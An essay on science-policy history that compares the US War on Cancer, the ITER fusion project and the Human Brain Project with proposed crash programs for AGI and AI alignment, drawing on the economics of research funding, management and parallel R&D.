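# Crash programs on unsolved science: cancer, fusion, the Human Brain Project, and what they predict for AGI and alignment

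## Three programs, their promises, and the AI proposals compared with them

A crash program is a large, urgent, centrally funded effort to reach a stated practical goal by a stated or implied date. The best known are the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which put people on the moon and gave such programs their popular name, moonshots. Governments have also launched programs toward goals that nobody yet knew how to reach, and the record of those programs is much less clear. The main cases are the US campaign against cancer that began with the National Cancer Act of 1971; the long effort to get energy from nuclear fusion, which led to ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in southern France; and the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023.

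People now propose crash programs for artificial intelligence, some to build it faster and some to make it safe, and they usually cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo as precedents. These proposals make it practical again to ask what a government gets for its money when a goal depends on science that nobody has worked out. The programs on cancer, fusion and the brain may be better guides, but that depends on whether and why they fell short, and people who know the history well disagree about both.

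### Terms

An engineering target is a goal whose governing principles people already know, so the remaining work is design, building and testing. For example, a kitchen extension may run late and cost double, but the builder knows how a wall carries a roof. A goal is unsolved science when nobody can yet say which mechanism or design would reach it. A family whose child has unexplained headaches is in that position, because they can pay for more appointments but no one can say which treatment the child needs.

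In an everyday crash program, a town with six weeks to raise a flood wall before the snow melts stops its other projects, hires every contractor within reach and pays overtime. This has a fair chance of working because a flood wall is an engineering target. It is much less obvious that the same methods would help with the headaches.

A progress measure is a number that people can measure during a program and that reliably tracks the distance to its goal. The kilometers remaining on a car's navigation screen are a progress measure, but the fuel burned isn't, because a lost driver burns fuel too. Research programs produce plenty of numbers like the fuel burned. The Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* reports more than 3,000 publications, 92 patent filings and 12 spin-off companies. These counts are good evidence that people worked hard, but almost no evidence of how close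 they came to a simulated brain.

Fusion has better measures of progress than most fields. It takes place in a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei. The usual measure is the triple product, which is the plasma's density times its temperature times its energy confinement time (roughly, how long it holds its heat). All three matter because the nuclei have to meet often, collide hard enough to fuse, and stay hot long enough for the reaction to release at least as much energy as the heating used. The other measure is scientific gain, written Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. A Q above 1 is scientific breakeven.

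ITER's target is a Q of 10, meaning ten times as much fusion power as external heating power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, the machine should produce about 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Its fuel is deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When their nuclei fuse, they release about 17.6 million electron volts, of which the resulting helium nucleus carries 3.56 and a neutron carries 14.03. Magnetic fields can hold the charged helium inside the plasma but not the uncharged neutron, so about a fifth of the fusion power goes back into heating the fuel. At 500 megawatts, that fifth is 100 megawatts, twice what the external heaters supply. Physicists call a plasma that mostly heats itself a burning plasma, and ITER's main purpose is to create one.

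Even Q is incomplete, because it leaves out the electricity that a facility's lasers, magnets and pumps draw from the grid. The National Ignition Facility, a US laser laboratory, passed scientific breakeven in 2022, but *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (nuclear-news, November 2026) reported that nobody had yet built a reactor that generates more power than it consumes.

### What the sponsors promised

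The promises came in more than one version, and much of the later dispute is about which version to judge the programs by.

In January 1971, President Richard Nixon asked for an extra $100 million for a campaign to find a cure for cancer. He called for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon", as quoted in *Mission Possible?* by Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer center several of whose leaders helped to frame the resulting law. The law was much more cautious. In *The National Cancer Act of 1971* (1971), the U.S. Congress found only that new scientific leads "may significantly advance the time" when better prevention and treatment become available, and it set no date for a cure. On the day he signed it, Nixon himself called biomedical research "a notoriously uncertain enterprise" (*Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971*, 1971). The public still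 seems to have taken its expectations from his January appeal, as Memorial Sloan Kettering recalls a widespread belief that a cure was just around the corner.

The Human Brain Project also had a bold promise and a more modest official one. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, published the bold version while the project was still competing for funds. Markram (2012) included a chart that put a complete simulated human brain in 2023, and argued that nobody would need to unravel all the brain's mysteries first. The European Commission's *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (2013) described the official goal as a large experimental facility "for developing the most detailed model of the brain". A team could meet that goal without coming close to simulating a whole brain.

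ITER's promise was more precise and more modest than people tend to assume. Its members want it to show that a burning plasma is possible at scale and to test technologies for a later demonstration power plant. The machine will not make electricity. ITER's planners were badly wrong about time and cost. Early on, they projected that construction would finish in 2016 and experiments would start in 2020. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the schedule they adopted in 2024 puts first operation in 2034 and the first experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039.

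| Program | Start | Sponsor | Promised goal | Money promised | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Cancer Act | Signed December 23, 1971 | US federal government | A cure (Nixon); earlier arrival of better prevention and treatment (the statute) | $1.5 billion authorized for fiscal 1972–74, plus $90 million for cancer control programs (U.S. Congress) | No general cure; doctors can cure several cancers even after they have spread (Memorial Sloan Kettering) |
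| ITER | Conceived in 1985; treaty in force 2007; construction from 2010 | EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, US | About 500 megawatts of fusion power at Q = 10 | About $10 billion at first; $10.4 billion more since (Congressional Research Service) | Under assembly |
| Human Brain Project | October 2013 | EU, with national and private partners | A simulated human brain (Markram); a facility for modeling the brain (the Commission) | Up to €1 billion over ten years (European Commission) | Ended September 2023 without a whole-brain simulation; its data and software platform, EBRAINS, survives |

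The figures in the money column need qualifying. Congress authorized $1.5 billion for cancer, but an authorization only caps what later spending bills may provide. At the signing, Nixon put the program's current operating level at $337.5 million a year. The Human Brain Project ended up with €607 million, about three-fifths of the headline sum, according to *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, a *Nature* article reprinted in Scientific American. ITER's total cost is hard to establish. The Congressional Research Service's figures add up to a little over $20 billion for the whole project, while *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (Feore, 2026) cited an estimate from the EU's auditors of €25.8 billion for Europe's share alone. Much of the gap is probably because the members pay largely in finished components, so the total depends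 on how each of them values its own parts.

ITER is about fourteen years behind its original plan but is doing well against its 2024 schedule. The builders installed the sixth of nine segments of the reactor vessel almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and lowered the seventh into place in late November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

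None of the three fully fits the definition of a crash program. The cancer campaign had no target date, though the public thought it did. ITER has had many target dates but not much urgency, and 25 years passed between the first idea and the start of construction. The Human Brain Project comes closest, with one leader, a ten-year term and a goal that anyone could picture.

### AGI and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, but definitions differ. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave two in one sentence of its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). It described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and then added that they would outdo the best human minds at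 everything. A program might meet one of these standards well before the other.

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend, including in situations that nobody has tested. AGI is a capability, whereas alignment is a property that a capable system may or may not have. Engineers could build a system that does most intellectual work very well without knowing what it will do in situations its instructions don't cover, or a weak system that does exactly what they intend.

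The goals also differ in how a developer could show they had been reached. A developer can show that a system has a capability by having it perform the task. Reliability in untested situations is harder to show because, by definition, tests don't cover those situations. So the lessons of cancer or fusion might apply to one goal and not the other.

People have proposed crash programs for both AGI and alignment. The Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, while Chessen and Martell's *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) preferred Apollo as the model. For alignment, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) also used the Manhattan Project comparison, but out of worry about the dangers of AI rather than about failing to acquire it.

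The names matter because they set the reference class, the past cases used to predict a new one. Manhattan and Apollo were both successes. Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. But cancer, fusion and the Human Brain Project are hand-picked too, usually because they are famous for disappointing. Counting successes and failures among three cases could not settle much, even if the cases were drawn at random. They are useful for learning why each program went as it did.

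### Three readings of the record

One interpretation is that the science was missing. Craig Thompson, then head of Memorial Sloan Kettering, argued in *Mission Possible?* that NASA had all the physics it needed when it planned Apollo, whereas cancer researchers still lacked some of the basic science required to engineer a solution. If he is right, money could speed up the search for mechanisms but could not ensure that the goal was met on schedule, and the mistake was promising a schedule.

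Another reading blames money or management. People who think a program was underfunded want a bigger budget, while those who think it was badly run may expect more money to make things worse. At the outset of the cancer program, in May 1971, Nixon's *Statement Urging Congressional Action To Implement a National Cancer Program* (Nixon, 1971) warned that "money alone will not be enough" and that the organization of the work mattered as well. In 2014 more than 150 scientists signed a protest letter calling the Human Brain Project poorly managed, and within a year its board had disbanded the three-person executive committee.

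The remaining interpretation is that the programs succeeded at something other than their stated goals, producing what economists call spillovers. Thompson holds this view as well as the one about missing science, and the two are compatible. He describes the Cancer Act as an investment that brought large benefits, including the discovery of cancer-causing genes in people's own cells within ten years of the signing. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) credits the brain project with leading digital brain atlases and a new culture of collaboration, and EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* describes the panel's verdict as strongly positive. The Commission paid for the project and EBRAINS grew out of it, so neither is a neutral source, although the panel itself was independent.

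These readings can each be partly true of the same program. They differ on a few points of fact and judgment, starting with which goal to judge the program by. The discovery of cancer genes is a spillover if the goal was Nixon's cure, but it looks more like ordinary progress if the goal was the one worded in the statute.

They differ again on what another billion would have done. That depends on the field's absorptive capacity, the rate at which it can turn new money into useful research rather than higher prices or weaker projects. A shortage of money can explain slow progress if a field has more good ideas than it can fund, but if it has run out of good ideas, extra money mostly raises salaries and keeps marginal projects alive. The evidence has to be indirect, because nobody can observe how a program would have gone with more money.

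It is also hard to tell which spillovers the program caused. A spillover counts as a return on the program only if it would otherwise have come later or not at all. The United States and Japan launched brain projects at around the same time as Europe, and those projects, or ordinary grants, might have produced some of what Europeans now count as the legacy of their own.

The last disagreement, probably the most important for anyone planning a new program, is over whether the sponsors could have known at the start that the basic knowledge was missing. They did not think it was. At the signing, Nixon wrote that cancer research might be better placed than any other field to benefit from new money. Markram had working results to show. The 2012 chart ran from a single simulated neuron in 2005 to a column of 10,000 neurons from a rat's cortex in 2008 and a block of 100 such columns in 2011, with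 the human brain as the last point on the same rising line. Its axes were computer memory and speed, which were good measures of progress if computing power was the main obstacle to simulating a brain, but if neuroscientists did not know enough about how the brain works, the line could keep rising on schedule without bringing them much closer.

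## The view that money cannot replace missing science

In December 1969, a few months after the first moon landing, a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post told President Nixon that he could cure cancer. It quoted the cancer researcher Sidney Farber, who thought the country lacked "only the will" and the kind of money and planning that had gone into Apollo. Sol Spiegelman, then director of Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, thought much more was missing and compared the effort to "trying to land a man on the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". Bunk's *Richard Nixon’s War On Cancer Has Lessons For Biden’s New Push* quotes both men.

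Newton's laws matter in this comparison because they let engineers work out before a launch how fast the rocket has to go, how much fuel that takes and where the moon will be when it arrives. If the rocket falls short, engineers can tell by how much and why. Without the laws, a space agency could still use more money to build more rockets, but it would have little idea which failures had come closest.

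Arthur Upton, who directed the National Cancer Institute from 1977 to 1979, made a similar point about planning. People often asked him why the war on cancer had not moved as fast as the Manhattan Project or Apollo. He recalled his answer in *The Impact of the National Cancer Act* (Journal of the National Cancer Institute, 1991), a collection of anniversary statements by people who had founded or run the program. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were "essentially engineering efforts", he wrote, and their science had advanced far enough for people to plan and schedule the work in detail. Cancer depended on further research, and nobody could predict how much or what kind without first understanding the biology better. Planners can draw up a timetable for a hard engineering job, even if it overruns, but on Upton's account the cancer program had no basis for one.

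Upton had an obvious interest in an explanation that didn't blame the institute he had run. Craig Thompson, who ran a cancer center, had a similar interest when he contrasted cancer with Apollo. Explaining why basic scientists would resist talk of a "Cancer Moonshot", the name of a US initiative announced in 2016, he told Memorial Sloan Kettering that we "don't understand all of the basic science". So he still considered the science incomplete after more than four decades of funding. This points to a weakness in the view, because every field lacks some of its basic science. Unless people say beforehand how much is enough, they can blame any later disappointment on the gap.

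People also cite the historian Alex Wellerstein for this view, but in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) he objected mostly to the bomb project's secrecy. The secrecy kept nearly all of Congress from knowing about the project, hid a rise in cost from $400 million to $2 billion, and let a deterrent against Germany turn into a weapon for use on Japan. His breakdown of the spending does bear on missing science. About 80 percent of the money went to the plants that made the bomb's nuclear material, and 4 percent went to Los Alamos, the center of the scientific research.

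The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar wrote in Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project* that physicists had worked out the essentials of fission by about the summer of 1942, and that most of what followed was engineering and practical chemistry. He thought that a project to map the brain had more in common with the small-scale nuclear physics of the 1930s, when researchers were still finding out what atoms were like.

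The spending figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Factories cost more than physicists, so a project could spend most of its money on construction and still depend on an unsolved scientific problem. The bomb was also a risky project, even though the physics was known. In an earlier essay, *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2012) called it a "huge gamble" that was very unlikely to succeed when the funding began.

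### Nelson's explanation of uneven progress

The economist Richard Nelson spent decades on a more general version of the problem. His 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto* asked why rich, technologically advanced societies could not deal effectively with poverty or unequal schooling. Tabatadze and Kumpf, in *Orientation Failure?*, read him as saying that politics was only a small part of the trouble and the main challenge was to advance science and technology. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, Nelson (2011) again contrasted medicine, which can now prevent or cure many diseases that used to kill people, with methods of educating children, which have hardly improved.

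Nelson (2002) proposed a theory of why this happens in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*. He distinguished practice (what people do) from understanding (what they know about why it works), and argued that the two advance together. Strong understanding helps inventors see somewhat beyond current practice, so they have an idea of which paths look promising and which are probably dead ends. It also lets them test ideas cheaply without building the whole thing, as aircraft designers did with wind tunnels.

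Inventors have neither advantage where understanding is weak. Nelson concluded that spending heavily on better practice is "a poor bet" in such cases, and that sponsors should fund the science first. He admitted that scientists often make this argument for selfish reasons, and that a useful science might take a long time to build.

He still had to explain why some sciences are so much stronger than others. His tentative answer was that researchers build a strong applied science where they can experiment on the technology itself and get sharp, reliable results. Education researchers mostly can't. They struggle to specify a teaching method exactly, a method that works in one classroom often fails in the next, and its lasting effects may take years to appear. Medical researchers have an easier time because a pill is the same everywhere. People learned that limes prevent scurvy long before anyone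 discovered vitamins, and that aspirin relieves headaches before anyone knew why.

Scurvy shows that people can solve a practical problem without a theory, though in that case they needed a definite treatment and a clear result. So Nelson's theory is narrower than Spiegelman's remark suggests. In Nelson's view, the worst bets are in fields where researchers lack understanding and also can't learn much from trial and error. Nelson put breast cancer in this group because doctors had argued for years about which treatments worked without getting decisive evidence.

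### Three rules for a technological fix

Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a professor of science and society at Arizona State University, later reduced this thinking to three rules for judging when research is likely to fix a social problem. They published them in *Nature* in 2008, with vaccines as the example of success and the teaching of reading as the contrast. Arizona State University's *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* gives them as follows:

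1. The technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect link between the problem and the solution. A vaccine deals with almost everything that matters for preventing the disease, so it works well even in a "notoriously dysfunctional" health care system. No technology or method does as much for a child learning to read.
2. People must be able to judge the effects by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria. Vaccines have had opponents from the start, but their effectiveness is hard to argue against. No method of teaching reading has won lasting, widespread acceptance, and there is no compelling evidence that the teaching has become more effective over a century.
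3. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists. The first vaccine came from trial and error guided by folk wisdom, more than two centuries ago, and researchers have been improving on it ever since.

The rule about clear criteria comes close to requiring a progress measure. The rule about an existing core is hard for a crash program on unsolved science to meet, because such a program has, almost by definition, no core to improve. For such programs, Sarewitz advised sponsors not to expect or advertise success in the short or medium term, and to describe the work as a search for fundamental knowledge with a significant chance of failure.

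Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that the rules are neither necessary nor sufficient for progress. When Alessandro Volta invented the electric battery, he had no body of theory and no standard core to improve, and his first results were partly luck. The economists still recommend the rules as a screen, and they propose a scoring method that gives an overall score of zero to any technology that completely fails one rule. Taken strictly, that method could have screened out the battery. The rules seem more useful for deciding what a sponsor can honestly promise than for deciding what might work.

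Other writers apply Nelson's contrast to government missions in general. *Learning from Overrated Mission-Oriented Innovation Policies*, by Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, includes the War on Cancer among its cases and concludes that "wicked problems cannot be solved through missions". *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who favors such missions, for not explaining how the methods of a tightly constrained technical project would work on problems as socially entangled as poverty.

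This point applies only partly to cancer, fusion and the brain. A child's family might affect how the child behaves in a classroom, but nothing comparable affects a fusion reactor. If physicists have trouble building one, the reason is probably different from what holds back schools.

### Parallel routes and a shared mistake

A sponsor who doesn't know which design will work can fund several at once. Nelson (1959) made the classic case for this strategy in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the research organization RAND. He found it most attractive when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which of several designs was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the finished system.

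His better-known 1961 paper used the example of a new fighter aircraft, which Scherer (2011) works through in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Test flights then show whether the design is good or poor. A good design, which has a 40 percent chance, needs another $50 million and 20 months of work, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two, the chance of at least one good design rises to 64 percent, and the expected total falls to $88 million and 50.8 months. If each month of delay costs a further $1 million, three prototypes are best.

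Scherer pointed out that Nelson had left out the option of building the prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. With up to three prototypes in sequence, the expected cost drops to $80.4 million but the expected time grows to 65.7 months. Parallel routes mainly save time, so they suit a sponsor in a hurry. The Manhattan Project, for example, began with five methods of making bomb material.

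But in Nelson's example, every design eventually becomes a working aircraft. The Air Force just doesn't know which one will be quick and cheap to finish. When the science is unsolved, all the designs may fail, and for the same reason.

The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real program. Suppose a sponsor funds ten independent routes, each with a 20 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. With twenty routes it is 99 percent. Now suppose there is a 70 percent chance that all the routes share a false assumption, in which case none of them can work. Multiplying both figures by 0.3 lowers them to 27 and 30 percent. Doubling the money adds three percentage points, and no number of extra routes can raise the total above 30 percent.

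It might seem that the money achieves so little here simply because each route has become a worse bet. Allowing for the possible false assumption, a single route now has only a 6 percent chance of success. But if the routes were independent, even odds that poor would leave plenty for money to do:

| Illustration | Ten routes | Twenty routes | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent routes, 20% chance each | 89% | 99% | 10 points |
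| The same routes, with a 70% chance that all share a false assumption | 27% | 30% | 3 points |
| Independent routes, 6% chance each | 46% | 71% | 25 points |

Long odds on each route are a reason to fund more of them. A shared mistake isn't, because the extra routes inherit it.

There are reasons to think real research programs do share mistakes. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, called it unsatisfactory to assume that the risks of different projects are independent. In their model, competing teams choose projects that are too similar, because each team wants to win, while society only needs somebody to solve the problem. Central control doesn't necessarily help, since, as Scherer noted, a single organization running many trials may favor the same broad approach in all of them.

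Dasgupta and Maskin also mentioned the opposite case, in which a problem has only one right approach and nobody knows beforehand which it is. If a sponsor has listed ten approaches, the right one is among them, and each project is a fair test of its approach, then funding all ten guarantees success. That guarantee no longer holds if the right approach isn't on the list.

### The argument in steps

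The view that the science was missing comes down to four premises and a conclusion. The cases test different premises.

1. When the program began, nobody knew which mechanism or design would reach the goal. Fusion is a hard test of this, because physicists knew exactly which reaction they wanted and may have lacked only the money to build large enough machines.
2. Researchers couldn't make up for this by trial and error, because they had no quick and reliable way to tell whether they were getting closer. Fusion tests this premise as well, since the triple product gave physicists a good progress measure. So does alignment, where success is harder to show.
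3. More attempts would not have helped much, because they would have shared the same gaps in knowledge. The Human Brain Project tests this, since so much of Markram's plan rested on a single assumption about computing power.
4. Money for basic research might have filled the gaps, but nobody could have said when. The cancer program is the best test, because it spent heavily on basic biology for decades.

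If all four premises are true of a program, no one could have relied on a bigger budget or better managers to reach its goal by a set date. People disagree about whether the first premise is true of AGI. Some expect that improving existing systems will be enough, while others think a basic idea is still missing.

A sponsor can use the argument to choose among future programs only if people can recognize missing science at the start. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are useful evidence on this, as are the failed programs, because in each case officials had to judge whether the science was ready before they knew the outcome.

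### Paying for the missing idea

An obvious objection is that a program can pay people to look for the missing idea, as well as fund attempts to reach the goal.

The founders of the cancer program said they had planned to start with basic research. Benno Schmidt, the investment banker who chaired the Senate's advisory panel, recalled in 1995 that nobody had known what cancer was, and that any hope of a cure depended on doing this research first. According to Memorial Sloan Kettering, many scientists opposed the program because they expected it to rush into applied research instead, without the knowledge to make that research productive.

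The program's leaders later reported that Schmidt's approach had won. Jonathan Rhoads, one of the contributors to the Journal of the National Cancer Institute's anniversary collection, remembered fears that the money would go on "endless trials of new drugs", but wrote that most of it went into research on how cancers arise and how cells grow and divide. Vincent DeVita, who directed the National Cancer Institute from 1980 to 1988, reported that in the 1980s the institute had about a quarter of the budget of the National Institutes of Health, its parent agency, but supported half of the molecular biology research in the country. Both men had helped to run the program they were praising, so their verdicts deserve some discounting, though the budget figure is harder to dismiss.

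The illustration with ten routes also supports the objection. Suppose the sponsor takes enough money to fund ten more routes and spends it on checking the assumption that all the existing routes share. If the assumption is false, say the researchers have a one-in-three chance of finding a sound replacement, and the sponsor can then base ten equally good routes on it. The chance of success rises from 27 percent to 48 percent, compared with 30 percent if the sponsor doubles the number of routes. Even with a 5 percent chance of finding a replacement, checking the assumption would be a slightly better use of the money.

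So money can help when science is missing, and Nelson advised spending it on the science. But he saw that researchers may learn a great deal that is of no practical use. Brain scientists have produced precise findings about perception and thought, he wrote, but these are many steps away from anything a teacher could use. Foss, in *Grand Challenges, Pasteur’s Quadrant, and the Knowledge Problem*, is skeptical of large mission-oriented programs for other reasons. He accepts the political scientist Donald Stokes's point that important science has often come from work on practical problems, as Louis Pasteur's did. But he denies that this justifies such programs, partly because he doubts their assumptions about how discovery works and what incentives institutions have.

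Timing is the greater difficulty for a crash program. In the illustration, the ten routes can't start with a sound basis until somebody finds the replacement, and nobody knows how long that will take. A sponsor can pay for the search, but can't then set a firm date for reaching the goal. In the cancer program, people outside the field had liked the idea of a cure by 1976, the U.S. bicentennial. DeVita wrote in 1991 that this was "too optimistic, and everyone knew that". In the same collection, Nixon remembered having high hopes for a complete cure soon.

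## The replies: too little money, poor management, or success of another kind

Programs can also miss their goals for reasons other than gaps in the science. The sponsor may have paid for only part of the plan, or the managers may have spent the money badly. Or the critics may be judging the program by a goal it never really had. Evidence could support or undermine each reply, but a program's defenders rarely say beforehand what would change their minds.

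### Too little money

If a program never receives its planned budget, its plan has not been tested. Fusion researchers make this argument about a 1976 US plan, which the government never funded at the level the planners had requested.

The argument that a program had too little money is most convincing when its planners named the budget they needed before the work began, because the leaders of any disappointing program can say afterwards that they needed more. It is also stronger if they can name projects that were ready to start but that the sponsor rejected to save money. The clearest evidence against it would be a program that received all the funding its planners requested and still stalled.

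The argument that there was too little money fits the cancer program's second decade better than its first. In a 1991 statement reprinted by The Cancer Letter, Senator Edward Kennedy, a main sponsor of the National Cancer Act, said that the National Cancer Institute's annual budget had grown from under $200 million to $1 billion in the program's first decade. Prices more than doubled over those years, so the budget grew a little over twofold in real terms. In the following decade, by Kennedy's account, the institute's budget fell 6 percent in real terms while the budget of its parent agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), rose 27 percent.

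A bigger budget helps only if the projects just below the funding line are worth doing. In *Taking Stock*, a review of what economists know about NIH funding, Sampat describes how he and three colleagues tested this. They used reviewers' scores to identify the funded grants that a 40 percent smaller NIH would have refused. Of the drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 that they studied, 51.4 percent had a patent citing research from at least one of those grants. A citation doesn't prove that the drug depended on the research, but the lower-ranked projects evidently had some value.

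### Too much, too fast

The opposite worry is that a field can't use a large sum quickly. Between 1998 and 2003, the US government nearly doubled the annual budget of the NIH, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. This increase is a good test of that worry, although it wasn't a crash program because it had no single goal. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) used it to work out what a similar surge might do in those fields.

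Spending rose 76 percent over the five years after adjusting for consumer prices, or 66 percent after adjusting for biomedical research prices. Research prices therefore rose only about 6 percent more than consumer prices, so most of the increase seems to have paid for more research rather than higher prices.

The extra results are harder to find. The number of biomedical publications from US laboratories kept growing at a steady rate. Biology and medicine did not increase their share of US scientific articles, even though their share of the basic research budget grew. Freeman and Van Reenen cite an earlier study of scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000, which found that winning had only a small effect on how much they published.

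None of this proves the money was wasted. Freeman and Van Reenen pointed out that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and counting articles ignores their quality. Most scientists believed the doubling had sped up discovery. The two economists concluded only that the data were consistent with a slower increase having done more.

The damage is much easier to see in the years after the growth stopped. The budget rose 3 percent in 2004 and not at all in 2007, and by then it had lost 10.9 percent of its purchasing power. The table adds together Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for first-time and experienced applicants for R01 and equivalent grants. The R01 is the standard NIH grant to an individual scientist's laboratory.

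| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate | 31% | 30% | 21% |

In 2006 the agency made fewer of these awards than in 1998, even though its budget had nearly doubled, partly because grants had grown. *National Institutes of Health research project grant inflation 1998 to 2021* reports that the average real cost of a grant rose during the doubling and fell afterwards, though it attributes changes in real costs mostly to changes in the mix of grants. Scientists responded to the worse odds by applying more often. Freeman and Van Reenen reported in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that by 2007 successful applicants were submitting about two proposals for each award, and they worried that scientists would retreat to safe, fashionable topics.

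They explained the aftermath with a model that economists normally apply to factories. The number of scientists working this year equals last year's number, minus those who leave, plus the newcomers:

K(t) = (1 − δ) × K(t−1) + I(t)

K is the number of scientists, δ is the share who leave each year and I is the number of newcomers. Suppose a field has 100 scientists and 5 percent leave each year, so it has room for five newcomers a year. If a sponsor wants 150 scientists in five years and the field grows by ten a year, it has to take in 15 newcomers in the first year and 17 in the fifth. Once it reaches 150, it needs only seven or eight a year, so more than half the openings disappear even if the budget isn't cut.

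The NIH's real budget did fall, and postdocs, researchers in temporary jobs after their doctorates, bore much of the burden. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 percent of those in the 2000s to do so.

The two economists recommended growing slowly, because setting up five laboratories at once is probably more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. That is sensible advice for an agency that will still be funding research in thirty years, but it is less useful to the sponsor of a crash program, who may knowingly pay extra to save time. Such a sponsor should still plan for what happens to the people the surge brings in.

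### Higher pay and reluctant scientists

Most research money goes on salaries, and a country can't train many more physicists at short notice. Goolsbee (1998) argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that a large part of any increase in government research spending therefore goes into higher pay for existing scientists. He used wage data from the Current Population Survey, a US household survey, and found that such spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially in occupations tied to defense, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

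Virginia Postrel's article about Goolsbee's work, *rerouting the pork barrel*, notes that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, got no such raise. This makes it less likely that something else was raising pay for all engineers. He concluded that the usual estimates of how well research spending works may be 30 to 50 percent too high. The higher pay also raises costs for companies that get no government money, so public research displaces some private research.

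The NIH doubling appears to have raised prices by much less than this might suggest, probably in part because American laboratories could recruit from abroad. Freeman and Van Reenen found that much of the growth in postdocs came from people born outside the United States, about half of whom had also trained elsewhere. A secret or military program would have trouble recruiting abroad.

Higher pay does eventually attract more people. Freeman and Salzman write that the US effort to overtake the Soviet Union in space created a sudden demand for engineers and physicists. Students took years to learn the skills, and in the model they describe, that delay causes cycles in pay, jobs and enrollment. A ten-year program could be half over before its first new recruits were ready.

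Redirecting people who are already scientists can be quicker, but it is expensive. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes, using NIH calls for proposals on set topics. Most NIH applicants can propose almost anything, so answering one of these calls may mean changing direction. Myers measured how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier work and looked at who applied. His model also adjusted for competition, because a large grant attracts rivals, and a scientist who expects many rivals may stay away. Without that adjustment, the model would underestimate how strongly scientists respond to money.

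Similarity mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that, in the raw data, being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. In his lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), Myers put the elasticity at about 0.1, which means that 10 percent more money moves a scientist's topic by about 1 percent on his scale. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a "qualitatively small difference", took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

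The premium did buy sponsors lasting changes in the direction of the winners' research, and Myers thought the extra cost might be more than offset because the calls attracted more productive scientists. He cautioned that his results apply to calls on the scale the NIH used at the time. A program large enough to offer whole careers might persuade scientists to change direction for less money.

These findings matter most when the science is unsolved, because the money mainly attracts people whose work is already close to the sponsor's description of the topic. If the missing idea is in a field that nobody considers relevant, the people most likely to have it are among the least likely to apply.

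### Poor management

People who blame management believe that better leaders would have produced more with the same money and knowledge. Ideally, they would test this by comparing two programs that worked on the same science under different management, or one program before and after a reorganization. The Human Brain Project changed its management partway through, and Europeans still argue about how much that fixed.

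There is decent evidence that management affects research in general. Sampat describes a study that compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, with similar scientists funded by the NIH. The foundation funds people instead of projects, waits longer before reviewing them, gives them detailed feedback and lets them change course. Its scientists produced more novel and highly cited papers, but also more flops. The study was not a randomized experiment, and the researchers doubted that a large public agency could copy a small foundation.

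Central direction has worked too. During the Second World War, the US Committee on Medical Research set priorities with the military and coordinated the work closely. Its results included mass-produced penicillin, blood substitutes and malaria treatments. But Vannevar Bush, who directed the wartime research office that oversaw the committee, stressed that many major wartime advances had relied on prewar basic research. So the committee's success is good evidence for tight management when the basic science already exists, but much weaker evidence when it doesn't.

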